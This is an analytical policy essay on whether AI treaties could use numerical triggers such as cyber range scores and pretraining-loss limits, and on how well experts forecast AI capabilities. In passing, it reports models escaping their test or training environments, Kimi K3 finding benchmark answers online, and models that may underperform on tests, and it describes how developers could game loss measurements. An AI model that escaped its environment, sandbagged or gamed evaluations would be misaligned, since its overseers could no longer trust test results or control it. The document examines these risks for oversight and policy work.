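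Finally, luck affects whether a model triggers the clause. Suppose the treaty restricts any model that completes the range at least three times in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time on average would meet that threshold in only about 62% of tests. If the company could take the test three times and keep the lowest result, it would escape the restriction about three times in four. The treaty therefore has to set the number of attempts and the rules for retests, as well as the threshold.

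### A score near the line

Suppose the agreed test has 200 separate hacking tasks and a pass mark of 70%, and a model solves 144 of them, or 72%. With a different 200 tasks of the same kind, it might have scored somewhat more or less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measures this uncertainty with the standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of tasks solved and *n* is the number of tasks. The result is about 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 6.2 points, so the model's success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be between 66% and 78%.

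If only the score counts, the agency restricts the model. If the agency must show that the whole range lies above 70%, it cannot restrict the model. If the company must show that the whole range lies below 70%, the agency restricts the model. States can write any of these rules into a treaty, but their choice determines whether an uncertain result favors the agency or the company. Adding tasks would narrow the margin of error only slowly, and cutting it to two percentage points would take about 1,900. AISI has only six hacking tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

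Miller adds that the formula understates the error when questions come in related groups. On one reading test, which asks several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the formula's result. If the same were true of hacking tasks that share the same software, the margin in the example would be about 19 points.

AISI's April post reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later that month, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the hardest tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos, according to Digital Today. If both reports refer to the same set of tasks, a treaty with a 70% threshold would have restricted Mythos on the first result and released it on the second.

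The simple formula works badly for a handful of attempts, which is all that an expensive cyber range allows. Testers can use the Wilson interval instead, as *CogniLoad* (2025), a test of reasoning, does:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

At the 95% confidence level, three completions in ten attempts are compatible with a long-run success rate between 11% and 60%, and six in ten with a rate between 31% and 83%. These intervals overlap so much that luck could explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, although the newer version also completed another cyber range that the older one had failed to complete.

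More attempts would narrow these ranges. AISI has published a tool that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. A treaty could adopt such a stopping rule, but the parties would need to fix it in advance. Otherwise, a tester could stop when the result looked convenient.

### From the first range to the hardest

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. It then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

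Two OpenAI models beat the UK's hardest cyber test, a simulated range, the first time AISI tested them. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

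The test conditions affect what these results mean. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to the attacks. One Windows defence was off because it worked badly in a simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in a router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned. But a larger budget or human guidance might have produced better results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which would take a trial with people.

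Under a treaty, a company facing a ban could go to court over that router and argue that its model never took the test the clause describes. AISI was free to weigh the mistake, and still concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale for hacking ability. An automatic trigger would need a rule for every such fault, or someone to decide which faults matter. It would also need a rule for runs that never finish.

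Suppose that in April states had written a treaty around The Last Ones that restricted every model able to complete the range at least once in ten attempts. The treaty would have applied to Mythos Preview immediately. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range, and that it also succeeded in three of ten attempts. If the aim was to keep models that can attack weakly defended networks away from the public, the trigger would have worked for at least the first few months.

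A harder case came in the summer with Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, tested K3 jointly with AISI and found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. That average does not show whether K3 would have completed the attack in a particular set of ten attempts. If it had failed by chance and then been released, nobody could have recalled it.

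By December the clause would have had a different problem, because it would probably have put GPT-5.6 Sol in the same class as GPT-6.2 Astra. Sol would probably have passed the first range, as GPT-5.5 had, but it never beat the hardened network, which Astra beat on every attempt. States that wanted stricter controls on Astra would have needed another trigger, tied to a range that did not exist when they signed.

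A treaty built around Zero Energy from the start would have avoided this. But the success rate went from zero to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so the choice of pass mark would hardly have mattered, and an agency that watched only the success rate would have had no warning that the next model would pass.

### Why a score stops meaning what it did

Companies usually want high scores because they help sell models. Under a treaty that restricts high-scoring models, companies would want low scores instead. Artificially low scores would let models escape restrictions they should face, and inflated scores would cause false alarms.

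A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. AISI's set of narrow hacking tasks is now saturated. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot estimate how long a task the models can handle. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that the results understate what the newest ones can do. That is reasonable for research, but a treaty that used the same limit would also understate what the models can do.

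Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how high open-weight models can score for a given amount of pretraining compute, and checked whether the limit from one period held in the next. It held well on four of six tests, but on difficult mathematics it kept rising, so newer models did better with the same compute. A score on those four tests would therefore give an agency little more information than a compute count, while a mathematics score could reveal efficient models that a compute threshold misses.

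Leaked questions can raise a model's score without any gain in ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment in August 2026 and found a benchmark's answers online. An expert would probably find the escape more worrying than any score, but a treaty clause that counts only correct answers would not cover the escape. However, Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that leaks had inflated the leading models' scores on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition.

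Under-elicitation, where the tester fails to draw out a model's full ability, has the opposite effect. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few basic tools and a limit of 50 messages, and it solved about 33% of a set of programming tasks. The best public setup for the same model reached 62.2%. Whether the model crossed a 50% threshold would therefore have depended on the testers' skill. The problem persisted in 2026, when GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of AISI's six longest hacking tasks under the token limit but solved it on every attempt when the limit was removed. Models may also recognise a test or underperform on it, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

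Developers can also influence the test conditions. In a small independent audit of Kimi K3, Agarwal (2026) compared the model running on Moonshot's own servers, with reasoning switched on and a filter active, to the model running elsewhere with neither. The results differed so much that Agarwal considers single scores too unstable for policy use. TechInformed reports that K3 went through only some of the official tests because of Moonshot's hosting setup, which made the estimate of its overall ability less certain. Neither case shows bad faith, but a company that can decide which version to submit, and on whose computers it runs, has a good deal of control over its score.

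### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a lower score or a less capable model?

Developers can also train a model for a particular test. They can raise its score on a commercial benchmark by training it on similar questions. Under a treaty, they might instead train it to score lower on the official test while leaving it just as capable elsewhere.

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for K3. A treaty that restricted models scoring above 85% on this test would have allowed the released version but restricted the one trained with the material.

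Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports Moonshot's statement that it had reduced the model's offensive capabilities. The evidence is a change in one score. If the model is less capable, it should also do worse on exploitation tests that Moonshot did not design, and still do worse when testers give it more time and better tools. It should also be expensive for others to restore the missing skill through further training. If the model fails any of these checks, the cuts lowered the score more than the capability. This distinction matters most for an open-weight model, because its users can train it on whatever they like. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out at the release that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out.

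The change may also be smaller than it looks. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. All four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved, although a multiple of 21 would fit as well. If there were only 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the cuts. The 95% Wilson interval for 17 out of 21 runs from 60% to 92%, which includes the uncut version's score.

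The cuts still plausibly removed some real ability, since a model cannot easily learn techniques it has never seen. But even the trimmed model did far better than K3. One likely reason, and the one AISI gives for the trend, is that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Moonshot could hardly have removed that ability without making the model worse at the work its customers pay for.

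### Goodhart's law and four remedies

These problems would get worse once a legal penalty depended on the score. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes unreliable when people use it as a target. A hacking test measures ability fairly well while nobody has much reason to influence the result. If a high score can block a product that cost billions, companies will look for the easiest way to lower the score, and changing the model's behaviour on one known test may be much easier than making the model safe.

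Keeping the test secret makes manipulating the score harder, because a company cannot train against tasks it has never seen. But the staff who write the tasks then control how difficult they are, and neither the company nor its government can check whether a pass mark of 70% is reasonable. The tasks may also not stay secret, because the company can record them if the model runs on its servers during the test.

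Rotating the test limits the damage from leaks, but then someone has to make sure that 70% on the new version means the same as 70% on the old one. Examination boards do this by comparing how similar groups of pupils perform on both papers. An agency could run a range of older models on both tests and set the new pass mark so that it separates the same models as the old one did. That works only if some of the models get middling scores. On Zero Energy, one model always failed and two always succeeded, so any pass mark between zero and 100% would divide them the same way. Staff would then have to judge whether the new test was equivalent.

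Using several tests at once makes it harder to manipulate the result, but the tests may disagree. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates from two sets of hacking tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

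On a third set, of shorter tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once. A rule that restricts models scoring above 50% on any test would therefore restrict GPT-6 Astra, while a rule that requires scores above 50% on every test would not. Both models also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the designers' labels are a poor guide to which tasks are difficult for a model. A treaty could fix a formula for combining the scores, but staff would have to replace each test as it became saturated and decide how to weight the new one. Adding tests also makes false alarms more likely if any one test can trigger a restriction. If each of five tests had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, such a rule would flag a harmless model 23% of the time.

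The most durable option is to name the capability in the treaty and let the staff choose the test. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking works this way. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. With wording like this, an agency could have moved from The Last Ones to Zero Energy without asking states to amend the treaty. But staff would have to decide what counts as "many" systems, how well protected they must be, and whether success in a simulation with no active defenders is good enough evidence. OpenAI initially concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, a judgment about evidence that no pass mark would have produced.

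States could limit this discretion by requiring staff to publish the pass mark, the number of attempts and the token budget before a model arrives, and to apply them to every developer until a fixed date. Staff could not then tailor the standard to a rival's model. The tasks themselves could stay secret. The longer the fixed period, however, the more likely the test is to become outdated before the period ends. Just under eight months after announcing that a model had beaten its small, weakly defended network, AISI announced that two had beaten its hardest one.

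## A limit on pretraining loss: the 2026 proposal and its critics

A hacking test stops being useful once every leading model passes it. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, has stayed useful much longer. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies use it to set common limits on their models. Within two weeks, a rival company and several independent researchers had replied in detail. Pachocki was proposing an industry standard with no treaty or agency behind it, but the exchange is the latest full argument about whether a single number can be used to limit AI, and most of it would apply to an international agency too.

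### What the number measures

A pretrained model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate the loss, testers look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm and average the results, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

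perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30. The loss is their average, 1.07, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.9. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Loss and perplexity determine each other, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

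Better training methods and data do not weaken a loss limit in the way they weaken a compute threshold. Suppose a company finds a training method, or cleaner data, that produces equally good predictions with a third of the computation. Its next run may fall below a compute threshold, but a loss limit would still cover the model because its loss is unchanged. This matters a great deal if efficiency is rising three- to sixfold a year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz in Don't Worry About the Vase, cites an employee of the model-testing group METR who gives this as a reason to prefer perplexity to compute alone.

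A company can apply the limit by measuring the loss during training and stopping in time. An outside agency would find this harder. Inspectors can estimate computation from chips and electricity use without access to the model, but to measure loss they need the model's predictions on text that was not in its training data.

### What OpenAI proposed

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If Pachocki is right that surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction, a limit on loss would also cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

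Pachocki published the loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, although this lets competitors see how the company is doing. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that some of the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI measured the loss on a sample of its own code and admits that the sample is small.

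Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when pretraining loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, using perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

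The loss limit would therefore determine when companies had to stop, but someone would have to judge when they could continue. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that without such limits, cautious companies would fall behind. They gave OpenAI's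 own experience as an example. When an AI agent broke out of its training environment in September, the company temporarily stopped both training and testing its strongest models, and they said that this had put it at a real disadvantage against competitors.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not. States would have to settle all three before they could sign a treaty.

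### Four difficulties that Pachocki conceded

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the problems that Pachocki raised. Companies' figures are hard to compare. A given loss does not correspond to any practical test of what a model can do. The measure leaves out advances made after pretraining. Since text is never completely predictable, the loss must have a minimum, but nobody knows what it is.

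Losses are hard to compare between companies partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 1,170 for both. The loss is 0.90 if one company's software divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, but 0.65 if another's divides it into 1,800, which is already below the range that Pachocki associates with transformative capabilities. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would reach Anthropic's models first. OpenAI staff quickly answered that they could adjust for this. One way is to divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen and colleagues, who write for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test text for all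 companies.

The lack of a known link between loss and performance on practical tests is harder to fix. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A council could agree on a limit of 0.70 without knowing whether the first model able to take down a power grid would have a loss of 0.75 or 0.65. Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned, because they see this and the unknown floor as problems about when to slow down, and they think companies should slow down now. That answer would not help an agency whose member states disagree about whether to slow down yet.

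### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve and describing three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses internally. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

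| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A limit anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. The difference in scores is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

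The longer record supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may distort the comparison. If companies had agreed in 2023 on a limit just below GPT-5.2's loss, it would have blocked GPT-4.5 and little else from OpenAI before 2026. The same limit would be much more restrictive now, because the loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3.

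Kaplan's next objection is that companies could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model, for example by changing how they train. The last is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against human intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with a way to score them) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial. If Kaplan is right about that risk, the limit could make each new gain in capability more dangerous.

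Kaplan would track loss alongside three other measures: how capable the finished model is overall, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic had already begun to publish related figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's research that AI carries out, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

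The two sides are closer than Faisal (2026) suggests in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, which presents the reply as a rejection of OpenAI's plan. Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and would keep it among the measures. But a limit that uses four measures is a different kind of rule from a limit on loss alone, because someone has to decide what happens when a model looks ordinary on three of them and alarming on the fourth. A model's ability to evade monitoring is also much harder to express as a number than its loss.

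### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. The study used 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each model before its later training, adjusted for differences in tokens, and fitted a simple equation:

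capability = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

Here capability is the model's score on Epoch AI's index, a different scale from the one Kaplan used. The important term is *c*, the yearly rise in score among models with the same loss. It was 6.9 points, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast as progress overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured the loss on web text instead of code. This partly answers another of Ord's objections, that OpenAI's curve may look steep because recent models train more heavily on code.

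If the same holds for the leading closed models, a fixed limit on loss would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does. Companies in the sample were free to improve pretraining, and under a limit they would move researchers and computing power to the methods that remained legal. Progress at a fixed loss might then be faster than 52%. Larsen and colleagues go further and think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build more capable systems without breaking the limit.

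An agency would therefore still have to tighten the limit over time, as it would with a compute threshold, but to account for improvements in reinforcement learning rather than in pretraining.

A limit also leaves companies free to look for better pretraining methods that they are not yet allowed to use in full. Larsen and colleagues call this stored-up progress an overhang. A spy could steal the methods and pass them to a developer outside the agreement, or a company could break the limit and very quickly reach the level it would have reached without it. Stein-Perlman considers this a reason to limit AI research itself, preferably by capping the computation that companies use for it. Larsen and colleagues also want restrictions on pretraining research, but would accept the limit without them. Almost every way of slowing AI down creates some kind of overhang, and they think an overhang does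 net harm only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the delay. That burst might never come if states kept the limit in place or relaxed it gradually.

### Who decides what counts as gaming

Larsen and colleagues give an absurd example of how a company could cheat. It could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z because it gives zero probability to every token containing one. Since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite, and the model would comply with any limit.

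Auditors would notice that immediately, but a milder version could still help a company a lot. Suppose a company trains a model to give a probability of one in a million to 1% of the tokens in the test text, choosing ones that hardly matter for its work. The negative logarithm of that probability is 13.8, so an average loss of 0.70 would rise to about 0.83, hiding ten months of progress at the 2026 rate.

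Stein-Perlman expects this kind of manipulation to be easy. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could fairly trivially sabotage its result on a known text, but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to manipulate. Both may be right, since Goodhart's law applies to any number that carries a penalty, but loss at least gives auditors something definite to investigate. Larsen and colleagues consider it harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case.

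Technically skilled auditors would read the company's training code and data. They might also train the model a little further to see whether its predictions suddenly improve, which would suggest that the company had hidden some of the model's ability. This would catch crude cheating, but some cases would remain unclear. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in a text, and end up with a worse score at predicting the next token. It might have changed its method to get round the limit or because the new method works better, and quite possibly for both reasons. A change to how it divides text into tokens, or to its mix of training data, would raise the same question.

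Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates, though Pachocki did not say who would. They expect people to notice the worst abuses and improve the standard over time. An international agency could adjudicate, but its staff would then have to judge whether a company had a legitimate reason for using an unusual training method. Better instruments eventually helped to settle the argument over the size of Soviet nuclear tests, but they would not settle a dispute about training methods, because a company and its auditors could agree on the loss to three decimal places and still disagree about whether the company had cheated.

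## How well experts judge what AI systems can do

Auditors who must decide whether a company manipulated its loss are making the kind of judgment that a numerical limit was supposed to avoid. How much an agency should rely on its staff's judgment depends on how often they would be right. Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas for seventy years, and researchers can now also compare experts' expectations of AI systems with what happened.

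### Formulas against experts in other fields

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate in 1954 with the book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A clinician can predict whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend by studying the file and forming an overall impression, or a clerk can enter the same facts into a formula fitted to earlier cases. Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons of the two methods, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

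*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the expert in only 6% to 16%, depending on the method of analysis. Experience did not eliminate the experts' disadvantage. A committee might not avoid this problem, because Grove and Meehl count group case conferences as judgment too in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

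Meehl did allow for exceptions. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the formula. This override is safe because the fracture is easy to verify and will almost certainly keep the professor at home. But Meehl worried that experts who are allowed to override a formula would find such exceptions too often, and so lose the accuracy the formula would have given them.

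Kimi K3's escape from its test environment is close to what Meehl called a broken leg, since it was a definite event that no test score captured. Anthropic's decision that a ratio of 2.53 was too close to its limit of 2.8 is different, because the staff used the same number as the rule but weighed it differently. They may well have been right, but Meehl distrusted this kind of override.

These studies don't show that a compute threshold would beat a panel of AI experts. Researchers could fit their formulas to many similar cases with known outcomes, such as prisoners who had or had not reoffended. Frontier models are few, each generation differs from the last, and there is no record of AI-caused epidemics to fit a formula to. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is an expert guess that lawmakers wrote into law, so the formulas' 10% advantage is not evidence of its accuracy.

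The same lack of outcomes makes it hard for experts to learn from their mistakes. On narrower questions, such as how well the next model will do on a test, they find out within months whether they were right, which seems to help some of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of test scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) both underestimated progress. By the second year the researchers' stated probabilities had become more realistic, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

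### Forecasts that fell behind the models

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* evaluates the forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. Experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

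On the full set of questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, individual forecasters were no more accurate than either of two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. This resembles Meehl's result, although many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving trends, which favored the rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

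The institute's study of biological risk, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, had a more worrying result. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting. Most thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025.

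This was a serious mistake by the experts' own estimates. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI already had that ability, which the experts thought was years away.

Experts should judge a model's abilities much better by examining it than by guessing, and the agency's staff would be examining models. Forecasts of what models will be able to do matter mainly for decisions made before training. For those decisions, staff should probably start from the trend and depart from it only when they know a clear fact that makes it unreliable in that case.

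Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress in 2026. METR measures the length of software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. Daily work with models does not fully prevent this error, since AISI's staff expected their hardest cyber range to challenge models for longer than it did.

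Experts do not always guess too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes another yearly survey, in which the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on test scores but too low on AI companies' revenue.

### What happened in a real laboratory

A model that beats virologists on a written test may still be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

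In a randomized trial, 77 people could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, while another 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The AI group did better on some measures. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the other group, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. When the team divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

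In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the uplift before the result was known. Experts expected much more uplift than the result showed.

| Share of novices expected to finish the core tasks (median) | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All forecasters, including biosecurity experts | 27% | 12% |
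| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their estimates were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. Only 17 virologists took part, so chance could explain part of the gap between the groups.

Claude Opus 4 was one of the models that participants in the trial could use, and Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on it a month before the trial began. The trial does not show that those safeguards were unnecessary, because Anthropic had found only that it could not rule out the danger, and the trial cannot rule it out either. So few people finished that the true success rate with AI could be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. For the same reason, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result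 to estimate the worst case, because a more skilled user with better tools might get more out of the same models.

The trial is better evidence that written tests overstate what a novice can do in practice. This fits Luca Righetti's doubts about what passing such a test proves; he is one of the trial's senior authors. But the results came out in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4, and companies had released better models by then.

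### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Kaplan wants companies to track, among other measures, how much AI speeds up AI research. Asking the researchers may not give an accurate answer, because people can misjudge this even when they have just done the work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, METR, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 experienced developers were given 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

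The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI. Specialists in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. Those who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, although the range of uncertainty still included a slight slowdown. METR (2026) believes the true gain was larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. Any agency that runs trials with people will have this problem, because it needs a comparison group willing to work without AI.

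The finding that people misjudged how AI affected their speed is harder to dismiss than the finding that it slowed them down. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. METR tentatively thinks they were more accurate because they knew about the earlier mistake, though they may have overcorrected. It advises companies to survey managers or productivity researchers instead of asking people about their own work. An agency should also want records of what the AI systems did.

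### Bias, scatter and pressure

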